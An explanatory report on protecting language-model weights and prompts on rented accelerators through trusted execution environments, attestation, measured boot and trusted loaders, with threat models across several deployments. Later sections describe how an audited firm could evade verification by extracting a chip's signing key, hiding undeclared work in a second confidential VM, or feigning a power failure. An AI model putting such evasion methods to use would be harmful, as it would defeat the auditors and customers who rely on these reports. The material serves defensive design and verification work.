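# Hardware-enforced verification of computation on untrusted cloud accelerators

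## Renting accelerators from a host that is not trusted

Confidential computing runs a program on somebody else's computer so that the operator can neither read the program's data nor change its code, and a remote party can check this without taking the operator's word for it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but not data in use, because a processor needs unencrypted numbers to do arithmetic, and whoever controls the machine can read them at that moment. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, defines the field as computation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area of a chip that can prove what it runs and whose memory and code the host's software cannot read or alter.

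Makers of central processors (CPUs) were the first to offer such areas. But large language models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that perform the same few operations on many numbers at once. An accelerator has its own memory, which the CPU's protection does not cover by default.

### The job and its parties

Suppose a developer has a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights (the numbers learned in training) take up 140 GB. An NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold them, so the developer rents a cloud server with eight GPUs and puts 17.5 GB of the weights on each. Customers send prompts and get text back. Later, an outside auditor wants to know whether the developer served the model it declared. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a provider may quietly serve a smaller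 model than the one it advertises, or one with more coarsely rounded weights, and that the customer sees only the result.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, distinguishes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. The service provider is the host, meaning whoever operates the server and its hypervisor, the program that divides the server among tenants. The example adds an auditor and the hardware vendor, whose signature all the others rely on.

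| Party | In the example job | Wants hidden | Wants proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The developer | Weights and architecture, from the host and the customers | That only a program it has approved can decrypt the weights |
| Data owner | A customer | Prompts and answers, from the host and preferably from the developer | That the program does inference and keeps no copy |
| Host | The cloud provider | Little of its own | That its staff cannot read its tenants' secrets |
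| Hardware vendor | The maker of the CPU or GPU | Signing keys, much of the chip's design | Nothing; the others depend on its honesty |
| Auditor | An outside checker | Nothing of its own | That the stated model and program ran, without sight of weights or prompts |

The developer and the customer distrust each other as well as the host, yet one program has to handle the secrets of both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic resolve this by making the program's source code public. The program is a generic loader that contains no secrets. It receives encrypted weights from the developer and encrypted prompts from the customer, decrypts both, runs the model and returns the output. Whoever compiles the source could still add something to the compiled file, so the paper recommends a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the same source into an identical file and compare the two.

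### What the host can see in an ordinary server

A CPU has cores, which execute instructions, and a few small, fast stores of data on the same piece of silicon. Nearly everything else sits in main memory, on separate chips connected to the CPU by a set of wires called the memory bus. The disk, the network card and the GPUs communicate with the CPU over different connections, usually PCI Express (PCIe). A GPU is close to being a second computer, with its own cores and its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the GPU's processor.

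Copying 140 GB to the GPUs word by word would leave the CPU little time for other work. Devices therefore use direct memory access (DMA). The driver, the software that controls the device, gives the GPU an address in main memory, and the GPU fetches the data without further work by the CPU.

The hypervisor runs beneath the tenants. It makes one physical server look like several virtual machines (VMs), each with its own operating system, and assigns pages of memory to each VM. Ordinarily, it can read every page.

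The weights are stored encrypted on disk, and the developer's VM decrypts them into main memory, where the host can read them. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of the VMs it runs. The GPUs then fetch the weights over PCIe, also in plaintext, and a device on the bus can copy them. This risk is practical, since *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on the memory and PCIe buses. Once the weights are in GPU memory, they are still exposed because the host administers the GPU. It can replace the GPU's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device), move the GPU to another VM, or use debugging features such as memory dumps to read the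 weights.

Prompts take the same path. Even if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the developer's VM, the prompt is plain text from there on, first in main memory and then on the bus. The answer comes back the same way.

### What a protected CPU adds

Confidential VMs are the form of TEE suited to a rented server. The CPU runs the whole virtual machine as a TEE and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both run existing software without source code changes, whereas SGX, an older Intel design, protects a single process and required developers to split their applications into trusted and untrusted parts.

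Each confidential VM has its own temporary encryption key. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller decrypts data on the way in from main memory, the cores work on the plaintext, and the engine encrypts the results on the way out. The hypervisor still assigns memory to the VM and can shut the VM down. It can see which addresses the VM accesses and when, but it can read only ciphertext from the VM's private pages.

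A confidential VM changes the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. On an ordinary server, this includes the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. A confidential VM removes these from the list, leaving the CPU with its vendor's firmware and everything inside the VM, from its boot firmware to the inference program. The Swiss NCSC, Switzerland's national cyber security centre, concludes that the operator is shut out only if the hardware works correctly, so the customer must now trust the hardware supplier. ANSSI is more reserved and does not consider the technology sufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

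However, encrypting memory gives little protection if the host can choose what runs in it, and the host starts the VM. A dishonest administrator could alter the developer's disk image to send the weights elsewhere, then start the altered copy with all the memory encryption in place. The developer needs to know what the machine loaded, so the hardware takes measurements. A measurement is a short hash of the code or configuration that the hardware loads, and it differs if even one bit of the input differs.

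A measured boot builds up such a record from the first instruction onwards. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. The host copies the VM's first code, normally its boot firmware, into memory and hands it to the CPU. The CPU hashes it and stores the hash where the host cannot change it.
2. The firmware reads the bootloader, hashes it, adds the hash to a measurement register and only then runs it.
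3. The bootloader does the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its start-up settings.
4. The kernel checks the file system that holds the inference program before it starts the program.

"Adds to" has an exact meaning here. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the rule is

new register value = H(old register value ‖ H(component)).

Software can extend a register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value depends on every component and on their order. If the administrator has planted a malicious kernel, the bootloader records the kernel's hash before the kernel gets control, and the kernel cannot then restore the register to the value that an honest boot would have given.

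ANSSI describes weaknesses in the chain. The CPU's launch hash does not cover memory pages that the host can add after the VM has started, so the record is complete only if each stage checks the next before running it. On the cloud offerings that ANSSI reviewed, the provider supplies the earliest code, often without letting customers inspect it. On these offerings, the checking also usually stops once the kernel is running, so it does not cover the inference program.

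Attestation gives the developer a convincing report of the measurements held in a remote server's register. The developer, as verifier, sends a fresh random number, and the CPU returns a signed report containing the measurements and that number. The developer then checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that the vendor or the software's author has published as correct. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. Trust in the signature depends on the root of trust, the component that everyone has to accept because nothing beneath it can check it. In practice, this is a secret key inside the chip, together with a certificate chain that leads to the vendor.

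An attestation report has to show that the chip is genuine with its protection switched on, and that the code is the expected code. ANSSI says that verifying the chip alone shows only that a TEE somewhere produced a report. The inference program might be running outside that TEE, in an ordinary VM.

### Why the CPU's protection stops short of the GPU

Devices cannot access a confidential VM's private memory, but this causes little trouble for most of them. When the VM writes to a disk, it encrypts the data in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer in shared memory outside the VM. The disk then fetches the ciphertext by DMA and stores it without needing to decrypt it. A network card can likewise deliver a message without reading it.

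A GPU is different because it must multiply the weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and it cannot do so with ciphertext from a conventional cipher such as AES, which scrambles the arithmetic relations among the numbers. The weights and the prompt must therefore be in plaintext in GPU memory at some point. As Gu and colleagues put it, the GPU has become a general-purpose computer in its own right, and protecting it requires a secure channel from the VM's private memory to the GPU, across a bus that the host may be monitoring.

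A developer who rents a confidential VM with an ordinary GPU attached protects the weights only until they are used. In the example job, this leaves 140 GB of plaintext in eight places that the CPU's key does not cover. NVIDIA has built protection into its GPUs since the H100 generation. For GPUs without it, other designs put a trusted loader in front of the GPU, a small attested program that alone decrypts the data. Both approaches still need the CPU's TEE. NVIDIA's version works only with a confidential VM, which holds the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the VM therefore effectively controls the GPU's protection as well.

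### Secrecy, code identity and correct results

People who call hardware "trusted" often merge three claims: that the host cannot read the data, that the machine loaded the stated code, and that the result is correct. The Consortium's paper comes close to doing this when it concludes that the results can be trusted because the data is secret and both data and code are intact. This reasoning is sound in a narrow sense. If nobody has altered the code or the data, the output is whatever that program gives for that input. But if the inference program silently truncates long prompts, the customer will get a wrong answer even though the program's measurement matches the reference value and the signature is valid.

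Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the same from the auditor's side. Identifying the code does not show whether it obeys a policy, so somebody still has to review the source or test the program. The generic loader adds to this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see an advantage in using one loader for many models, but its measurement can then be identical whether it loads the declared 70-billion-parameter model or a cheaper substitute. To verify which model ran, an auditor also needs a hash of the weights in the evidence.

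Secrecy depends on code identity as well as on the TEE. A genuine TEE keeps the hypervisor from reading a program's memory, but an altered program inside it can still send every prompt to an outsider over the network. If the unaltered program runs outside a TEE, the host can read the prompts from its memory.

Cryptographic methods that need no special hardware separate secrecy from correctness more cleanly. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertext without holding the key, which provides secrecy but does not by itself show that the server performed the right operations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves, bit for bit, that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, without requiring the verifier to trust any chip vendor. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they can reveal more than the truth of the statement, and repeated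 proofs would eventually leak closed weights. They also apply only to an integer version of the model. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the integer version's most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text set.

Homomorphic encryption cannot yet replace hardware at the scale of the example job. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that handles an 8-billion-parameter model with a 128-token input. Proofs are limited by how long they take to generate. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, or 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Xia and colleagues put the time to prove a single fine-tuning step at about a thousand times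 the time to run it.

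## Deciding whom to distrust

Cryptography alone is too slow for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the developer in the example has to rely on hardware. Any hardware design holds against some attackers and fails against others. Designers describe these limits in a threat model, which lists the attackers they expect, what those attackers can do, and which attacks the design leaves out. The developer needs its own threat model before comparing products, because two products labeled "confidential computing" can be built on opposite assumptions about whether the same person can be trusted.

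The word "host" covers several attackers. A curious administrator has a login on the server and wants to look around without leaving a trace. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor controls the server's VMs remotely but cannot enter the building. A technician can open the case and attach equipment, but may not have any passwords. The hosting company itself directs its administrators and technicians, and decides what to install, how long to continue an attack and what to tell its customers.

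Besides the host, possible adversaries include another tenant renting a VM on the same server, the hardware vendor, and a state. The vendor put the secret keys into the chips, though it may never see the chips again after the sale. A state that owns the site, or can give orders to its owner, may have all of the host's powers and some influence over the vendor.

The table covers these seven attackers in five deployments: a confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode; AWS Nitro, the hardware and hypervisor that Amazon builds for its own cloud servers; a design that Anthropic sketched in 2025 for accelerators without full protection of their own; the private AI services of Apple, Google and Meta, whose operators try to make users' data unreadable even to themselves; and a confidential deployment in which an auditor is checking the host. "Trusted" means that the developer, or the auditor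 in the last column, depends on that party's good conduct.

| Attacker | Confidential VM and GPU | AWS Nitro | Anthropic's 2025 design | Private AI services | Host under audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious administrator | Chip keeps them out | AWS provides no way in | Provider must keep them out | Chip keeps them out, and users can check | May act on the firm's orders |
| Compromised hypervisor | Cannot read or alter; can stop the job | Trusted | Trusted | Cannot read or alter; can stop the job | Firm controls it and can start undeclared VMs |
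| Another tenant | Chip keeps them out | Hypervisor keeps them out | Hypervisor keeps them out | Service must keep its users apart | May be the firm's own hidden work |
| Technician with physical access | Chip resists some taps on the buses, not probing inside the package | AWS guards the site | Provider guards the site | Chip resists some attacks; company guards the site | Works for the firm |
| Host as a company | Chip blocks its software; physical access remains | Trusted, under contract | Trusted | Tries to shut itself out | The adversary |
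| Hardware vendor | Trusted | Trusted; AWS supplies the root of trust | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, but open to pressure |
| State that owns the site | Beyond the stated goal | Depends on AWS's resistance | Depends on the provider's resistance | Depends on the company's resistance | The adversary, under a treaty |

The vendor's row barely changes across the columns. Most of the other differences come from the hypervisor, which some designs distrust and others rely on for protection.

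### What the chip makers promise

In its 2022 paper, the Confidential Computing Consortium sets the goal that attacking a running TEE should not be "economically or logically viable" for the platform's owner. Viability depends on the attacker's budget, and the Consortium concedes that it may differ for state actors and some academic institutions.

The Consortium expects TEEs to defend against attacks through the host's software and firmware, attacks on the attestation protocol, and simple physical attacks such as listening on a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes prolonged or invasive attacks on the chip, tampering with the processor during manufacture or key generation, and denial of service. Only some vendors cover attacks on data integrity, including replay (sending a program an old message that was once valid).

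Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, include replay attacks in their threat model, which is otherwise much the same. Hopper is the generation of the H100, and Blackwell is its successor. According to Gu and colleagues, this model assumes an attacker who administers the GPU and may also control the boot firmware and attached devices, tamper with traffic between the CPU and GPU, or remove the GPU from the server.

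Such a host can always switch the machine off. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the memory keys are temporary and disappear when the VM ends or the GPU resets, so the developer loses its service but not its weights. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes attacks that open the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, where the weights are stored in plaintext. Gu and colleagues explain that the dense, layered packaging makes this difficult and that an attempt would probably ruin the chip.

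Intel promises less protection for main memory than NVIDIA aims for. NVIDIA's stated goal is that an attacker should learn nothing from the PCIe bus or the memory bus by using an interposer, a device inserted between two components to tap their traffic. The GPU's own encryption covers PCIe, but NVIDIA depends on the CPU vendor to protect main memory. After researchers used an interposer to work out plaintext from encrypted memory on Intel servers, Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope. The weights pass through main memory on their way to the GPU, so a developer who pairs an Intel CPU with an NVIDIA GPU should plan around Intel's narrower promise.

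The example job has another exposed link. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that an eight-GPU H100 server does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results to run one model together, so anyone who tapped the link would see numbers computed from customers' prompts. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

Side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power use or similar traces, are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the threat model. The Consortium says its assurance of secrecy assumes that no exploitable side channels exist, and it makes TEE vendors, other suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for preventing them. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode to guard against such attacks. NVIDIA engineers note in ACM Queue that a separate developer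 mode re-enables the counters, and that the attestation report shows when this mode is on.

All these protections are against attacks from outside the VM. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) excludes flaws in the VM's own operating system and programs, and adds that protection depends in part on the physical security of the data centre. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally worried about attackers who run programs on the system or reach it over a network or a few ports such as USB. In a confidential VM the host is no longer trusted, so they must also consider hostile input from the hypervisor.

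The hardware helps only if someone checks its attestation report. A developer who moves to a confidential VM but never requests the report will not notice if an administrator starts the job on an ordinary VM. The Consortium's 2026 paper describes this arrangement as exposed to downgrade attacks and does not classify it as confidential computing.

State adversaries are harder to guard against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research institute, that recommends TEEs with protection against physical attacks wherever weights must survive theft attempts by state-backed groups. The chip makers promise only part of this protection. According to ANSSI, confidential computing also does not by itself meet the requirements for protection against non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, ANSSI's standard for cloud providers.

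### Trusting the provider's hypervisor

AWS defines confidential computing as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect customers' code and data from outside access during processing, and it considers protection from the cloud operator the most important part. Unlike the Consortium's definition, AWS's does not mention attestation. It allows designs in which tenants must trust the provider's hypervisor, as long as the provider's staff cannot use it to see tenants' data.

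Nitro follows this plan. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no person or system at AWS can log in to a Nitro host or read a VM's memory. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company extending the claim to data that customers send to GPUs and to Amazon's own accelerators, Inferentia and Trainium. When a GPU's confidential mode is off, the hypervisor can read GPU memory, so Nitro's protection there depends on the hypervisor giving nobody a way to do so.

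Customers have several kinds of evidence that Nitro limits what AWS operators can do, but they cannot gather any of it themselves. According to Redford's *Public Report* (2023), AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture against specific claims. AWS (2026) reports that the review affirmed all of them, and notes that its service terms make the limits on operators legally binding. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes work to verify the hypervisor formally, by proving mathematically that its code meets a specification. The proof addresses mistakes in the code and the contract governs the company's conduct, but neither shows a tenant which code a particular server is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic remark that outsiders have difficulty verifying such controls.

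AWS offers attestation through NitroTPM, which lets a customer prove which software started on its VM. This helps protect against the customer's own staff, and AWS recommends it for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about AWS, because the root of trust is AWS's own Nitro Controller, according to *The components of the Nitro System*, so the customer still has to trust AWS. AWS also controls physical access to the data centers, strictly so according to its *Nitro System security in context*.

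Anthropic came to a similar division of trust for a different reason. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes early research on a trusted loader that runs in its own VM, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the inference server. A key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's measurements, and the loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic wanted encrypted memory that would protect against a malicious hypervisor, but it judged that methods for sharing such memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. In the meantime, it relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre.

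The design therefore protects best against an intruder in Anthropic's own serving software, which is large and changes often. Such an intruder can send requests to the loader but cannot read the weights. The design adds little protection against the cloud provider, a gap Anthropic says it intends to close.

### Operators that shut themselves out

Apple, Google and Meta (for WhatsApp) have published designs for AI services in which the company is both developer and host. Gloria Z describes their common aim as proving to users that the company cannot see their data, rather than promising not to look. Before a user's phone sends a prompt, it checks the TEE's attestation and opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The companies also publish software images or release logs so that outsiders can inspect what the attestation refers to.

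The attacker here controls the company's own infrastructure, including the system that assigns requests to servers. They could send one person's prompts to a compromised server and leave everyone else's alone, so spot checks by other users would find nothing wrong. The countermeasures Gloria Z lists include relays that hide who is asking and public logs that expose a release made for one victim.

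Still, the company owns the building and chooses the hardware. The arrangement works well enough while the company wants its own security to hold, whether to win customers or to protect itself from its staff. Gloria Z doubts that this commercial motive extends to stopping the most extreme attackers, because making the service robust against them brings the company little extra benefit.

### When the host is the party under audit

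An auditor may want to know whether a company ran only the models it declared, and a treaty inspector may want to know whether a state's data centre trained something forbidden. The hardware is the same as before, but the host has different reasons to attack it.

A dishonest cloud provider wants to read its tenant's data. A dishonest firm under audit already has the weights, and wants instead to produce a convincing false record or leave some of its work out of the record. It therefore targets the key that signs attestation reports rather than the data in memory. Gloria Z points out that whoever obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a report for any measurement without having the chip at hand. A thief must break into a machine that holds the weights to steal them, but the firm may need the key of only one chip that the auditor accepts to forge a report.

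An audited firm also has physical control of the hardware. Cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee because the employer is watching, but here the firm itself owns the cameras and holds the keys. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a working group's public draft on continuous attestation, separates cloud servers from embedded devices partly because attackers often have physical access to embedded devices. An audited data centre is like an embedded device in this respect. Researchers have already extracted keys by tapping memory buses, and Gloria Z regards such extraction as one of the easier attacks open to a state in a treaty.

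The firm also has more time. The Consortium excludes attacks that need long access to the hardware, which is reasonable when the attacker is a technician on a night shift. But the audited firm may own its servers for years, and a state may have controlled the site before any agreement existed. The risk of ruining the chip is also a much weaker deterrent. It deters an attacker who has one chance at the GPU that holds a particular tenant's weights, but a firm with thousands of GPUs can practise on spares and accept some failures, at least where the key from any one GPU is enough.

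It is harder to decide whether to trust the hardware vendor. An ordinary tenant can reason that a chip maker would ruin its business by helping one cloud provider cheat. Under a treaty, however, the vendor may be based in the inspected country or depend on it for sales, and its government may value the outcome more than the vendor's reputation. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for the parties to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country. The Consortium's threat model excludes attacks on the processor during manufacture and on the generation of its keys, so it does not help with this decision.

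Collusion is also a risk, because the open loader design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic depends on parties with opposed interests reading the same source code. If the developer and host are one firm, or have agreed to cheat together, they no longer check each other. They can run the declared program in one confidential VM, with valid attestation, and undeclared work in a second. Neither VM can inspect the other, and memory encryption hides the second one from the auditor as effectively as it would hide a tenant from a snooping host.

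The threat models exclude denial of service as a nuisance, but a firm can use it to evade inspection. If it does not want to answer an auditor's request, it can report a power failure. Temporary keys are lost when the power is cut, which protects the tenant's data but also makes whatever the auditor might have examined unreadable.

### The example job under three hosts

The developer with 140 GB of weights and eight H100s may believe its provider is honest but worry that somebody will hack the provider. An intruder might steal a staff login or take over the hypervisor, but the provider still guards the building and will remove the intruder once it discovers them. With a confidential VM and confidential GPUs, the weights and prompts stay secret, the measurement still identifies the program, and an auditor can still believe a log entry that the program signs. The intruder can only take down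 the service. On Nitro, stolen staff credentials should give no access to a tenant's memory, but control of the hypervisor could expose all of it.

The intruder may have an easier route through the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer who keeps encrypted weights in the provider's storage and the key in the provider's key management service. An attacker who steals the developer's cloud administrator account can change the service's access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The developer can prevent this by running a key server on its own machine, but building the server securely and making it check attestation reports correctly are both hard.

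A curious provider controls the hypervisor, the building and, if the developer was careless, the key service. If the deployment trusts the hypervisor, the developer's only protection is a contract. Confidential VMs and GPUs still protect the weights and prompts from anything the provider does in software, apart from side channels, and the program's identity remains reliable. The provider can see when requests arrive and how much traffic they cause, and Gloria Z warns that matching the two can reveal who a user is. The unencrypted NVLink and the Intel memory bus remain exposed to a technician with the right equipment.

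A provider that went that far would risk the trust of all its customers for one tenant's model, so by the Consortium's economic test most providers should decline. This argument weakens as the weights become more valuable. A developer whose model would interest a state should not rely on the provider's reputation for security.

In the third case, the provider and developer are one firm under audit, so keeping the weights secret from the host has no purpose. Customers' prompts still have some protection, since the firm would have to attack its own hardware to read them, but nobody is guarding that hardware on the customers' behalf. The auditor can believe that a genuine key signed a report naming the declared program. This is enough to catch a manager who secretly swaps in another program without a laboratory's help, but it proves little if the firm is willing to extract a key. In either case,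 the report gives no assurance that the eight GPUs did no other work.

Anthropic mentions that other parties could validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. An auditor running such a server could withhold customers' prompts from any program it had not approved. However, Anthropic would still have its own copy of the weights and could run them on another machine without anyone's permission.

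## Choosing how the accelerator joins the trusted boundary

Once the developer knows whom it distrusts, it can decide where the 140 GB of weights may exist in plaintext. The CPU's protection covers the confidential VM but not the eight accelerators. Some accelerators have native protection and decrypt the data internally. For those that lack it, a trusted loader can decrypt the data. The developer can also leave the accelerator unprotected and have a trusted processor disguise the accelerator's inputs and check its results.

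### Native protection

Like a CPU's TEE, an accelerator with native protection isolates its memory from the host, decrypts incoming data, encrypts outgoing data, and signs reports about its own state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that it must switch off debugging and performance-measuring features while it works.

An accelerator can receive encrypted data in two ways. With end-to-end delivery, the accelerator either generates the decryption key itself or gets it from an outside key server that has checked its attestation report. Programs on the CPU pass along ciphertext they cannot read, so the CPU needs no TEE. With paired delivery, a confidential VM decrypts the data, re-encrypts it under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends it across. Plaintext then exists in two TEEs, so the developer has to verify both.

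End-to-end delivery has the smaller trusted computing base, but it is hard to build because most accelerators depend on CPU software to control them. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) addresses this dependence for GPUs. On an ordinary GPU, the driver decides which program gets which pages of GPU memory and writes the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. Anyone who controls the driver can map a victim's page into their own program and read it.

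Graviton still lets the driver choose where data goes, but only the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the host, may change the page tables. The command processor records the owner of every 4 KB page and blocks any mapping that would expose one program's page to another. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, this record takes 12 MB.

Graviton also changes the GPU's PCIe controller so that the host cannot address the protected part of GPU memory. It requires the manufacturer to burn a secret key into the chip. To start a session, an application sends the GPU a public key. The command processor creates a new session key, encrypts it with that public key and returns it in a signed report. The application then encrypts and numbers each command, so the GPU detects any command the host alters, drops, repeats or reorders. The application must run in a CPU's TEE or on a machine its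 owner controls.

Volos and colleagues leave the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged because they treat memory inside the GPU's package as safe from tapping. NVIDIA's threat model includes the same assumption. Volos and colleagues had no chip with the new features, so they emulated the features on existing NVIDIA GPUs. This tests the protocol and the software but not whether real silicon would resist an attack.

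A year later, Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, left the GPU alone and changed the CPU. Their system, HIX, moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, which is SGX's form of TEE. Only this enclave may reach the GPU's control registers. To enforce that rule, HIX needs new SGX instructions and changes to two parts of the CPU platform:

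- The unit that translates memory addresses checks that any request for the GPU comes from the enclave and matches an address the enclave registered.
- The PCIe root complex, where the CPU meets the bus, discards any attempt to reroute the GPU's traffic after the enclave has started.

Bulk data still passes through memory that the operating system can read, so HIX encrypts it, and a small program on the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

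HIX could protect other accelerators on the same kind of bus without their makers' help. However, the enclave can verify the GPU only by hashing its start-up firmware and resetting the card. Jang and colleagues leave physical attacks on the bus and on GPU memory out of scope, so HIX would protect a developer against a hacked hypervisor but not against a technician who taps the bus. They too emulated the new hardware.

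Microsoft and the British chip maker Graphcore put their design into silicon. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe extensions to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), which has 1,472 small cores and about 900 MB of memory on the chip itself. They added three pieces of hardware:

- A separate security chip on the board holds the device's secret, signs attestation reports and receives the decryption keys.
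- A trusted mode locks the host out of the IPU's memory and settings. The only way out of this mode is a reset that wipes the memory and the keys.
- Encryption engines between the PCIe connection and the cores encrypt and decrypt at the full speed of the bus.

The additions to the IPU itself take up less than 1% of its area and leave the cores unchanged.

This design achieves end-to-end delivery because the IPU's compiler schedules every calculation and data transfer in advance, so the compiled program fixes the whole computation. On a GPU, by contrast, software on the host controls the job while it runs and has to be trusted. A developer compiles the IPU program on a trusted machine, encrypts it and uploads it to the untrusted server along with encrypted data. The host starts the job. Each party that supplied code or data checks the attestation report and sends its key to the security chip.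 If the host tampers with a block of data or replays an old one, the IPU detects this and raises an exception, which the security chip handles, so the host can do nothing worse to the job than stop it.

Holding the example job's 140 GB of weights in on-chip memory would take more than 150 IPUs, and this prototype does not encrypt the links between IPUs. The link between the security chip and the IPU is also open to physical attack. Vaswani and colleagues say later chips could fix both weaknesses. Their software supported only one IPU, and they tested it by training small image classifiers.

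Serving many customers is also difficult because each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time. For a large and changing set of customers, Vaswani and colleagues suggest running a trusted program in a CPU's TEE that collects the requests and re-encrypts them under fewer keys. A chat service built this way would again need two TEEs, although the one on the CPU could be small and run on a different machine from the accelerator.

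NVIDIA chose paired delivery from the start. Vaswani and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, has to attest the GPU and set up the encrypted channel. The trusted computing base therefore includes the VM's operating system and driver as well as the inference program, but existing GPU programs run without changes.

The developer also has to trust much that outsiders cannot inspect. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of the protection and keeps most of its firmware closed, so independent reviewers have had to infer the design from intercepted messages and patents. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two processors inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names one and NVIDIA's patents name the other. They consider this harmless to security, because both processors are inside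 the trusted boundary. Their eight-GPU H100 server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested with one. A developer who needs all eight should confirm that the provider's exact combination of server, firmware and driver supports confidential mode across them.

### The trusted loader

An accelerator without native protection needs plaintext from somebody else. The loader's job is to keep the code that handles this plaintext small enough to review. In Anthropic's 2025 sketch, where the loader has a VM to itself, a request passes through the system as follows:

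1. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements, records the measured boot of the loader's VM, including whether debugging is switched off.
2. A key server checks this evidence and releases the decryption keys to the loader.
3. A customer's encrypted prompt reaches an API server. This server decrypts it, converts it into tokens (the word fragments that the model processes) and encrypts it again.
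4. The untrusted inference server receives the ciphertext and asks the loader to run the model on it.
5. The loader decrypts the tokens, sends them to the accelerator and starts the calculation. It has already decrypted the weights in the same way and never releases them.
6. The loader encrypts the answer and returns it through the inference server to the API server, which passes it to the customer.

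The loader acts as a "virtual accelerator" for the inference server, a device that accepts programs and data and contains nothing specific to the model's architecture. Unlike a real accelerator, which would run any program, the loader runs only reviewed programs that a secure build server has signed, so an intruder who controls the inference server cannot load one that copies the weights to the output.

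Anthropic suggests that the loader could also enforce rules, such as limiting how much data can leave a machine that holds plaintext weights or refusing to run a request without a signature from a safety classifier. This would give the developer controls that changes to the untrusted software could not remove.

The API server is a second place where prompts exist in plaintext. Anthropic says the server's security matters as much as the loader's but does not describe how to protect it. A customer who wants proof that nobody else reads the prompt would need evidence about both machines.

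The accelerator must also accept commands only from the loader. Otherwise, another program on the server could request the contents of its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to prevent this. One is hardware-enforced exclusive access, in which the CPU or hypervisor lets only the TEE reach the accelerator. It might reserve certain CPU cores for this access and set aside two areas of memory, one where the TEE writes inputs that only the accelerator can read, and one where the accelerator writes outputs that only the TEE can read. HIX is an elaborate version of this approach.

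The other way is to treat the entire VM as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it. This requires no special access rules, because everything that can reach the accelerator is already trusted. But the trusted part includes the VM's operating system and every service running on it. A flaw in any of these could expose the weights, and the developer must re-approve the VM's measurement whenever one of them changes.

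Neither arrangement hides the data on its way to the accelerator. An ordinary accelerator cannot compute on ciphertext, so the loader has to decrypt the weights before they cross the bus. Access rules control which software may address the device, but they do not stop an interposer from reading the bus.

Sending ciphertext for a program on the accelerator to decrypt, as HIX does, protects the data only if the program can keep its key secret. An unprotected accelerator has nowhere to store a key out of reach of whoever administers it, so HIX changes the CPU to prevent anyone else from administering the GPU.

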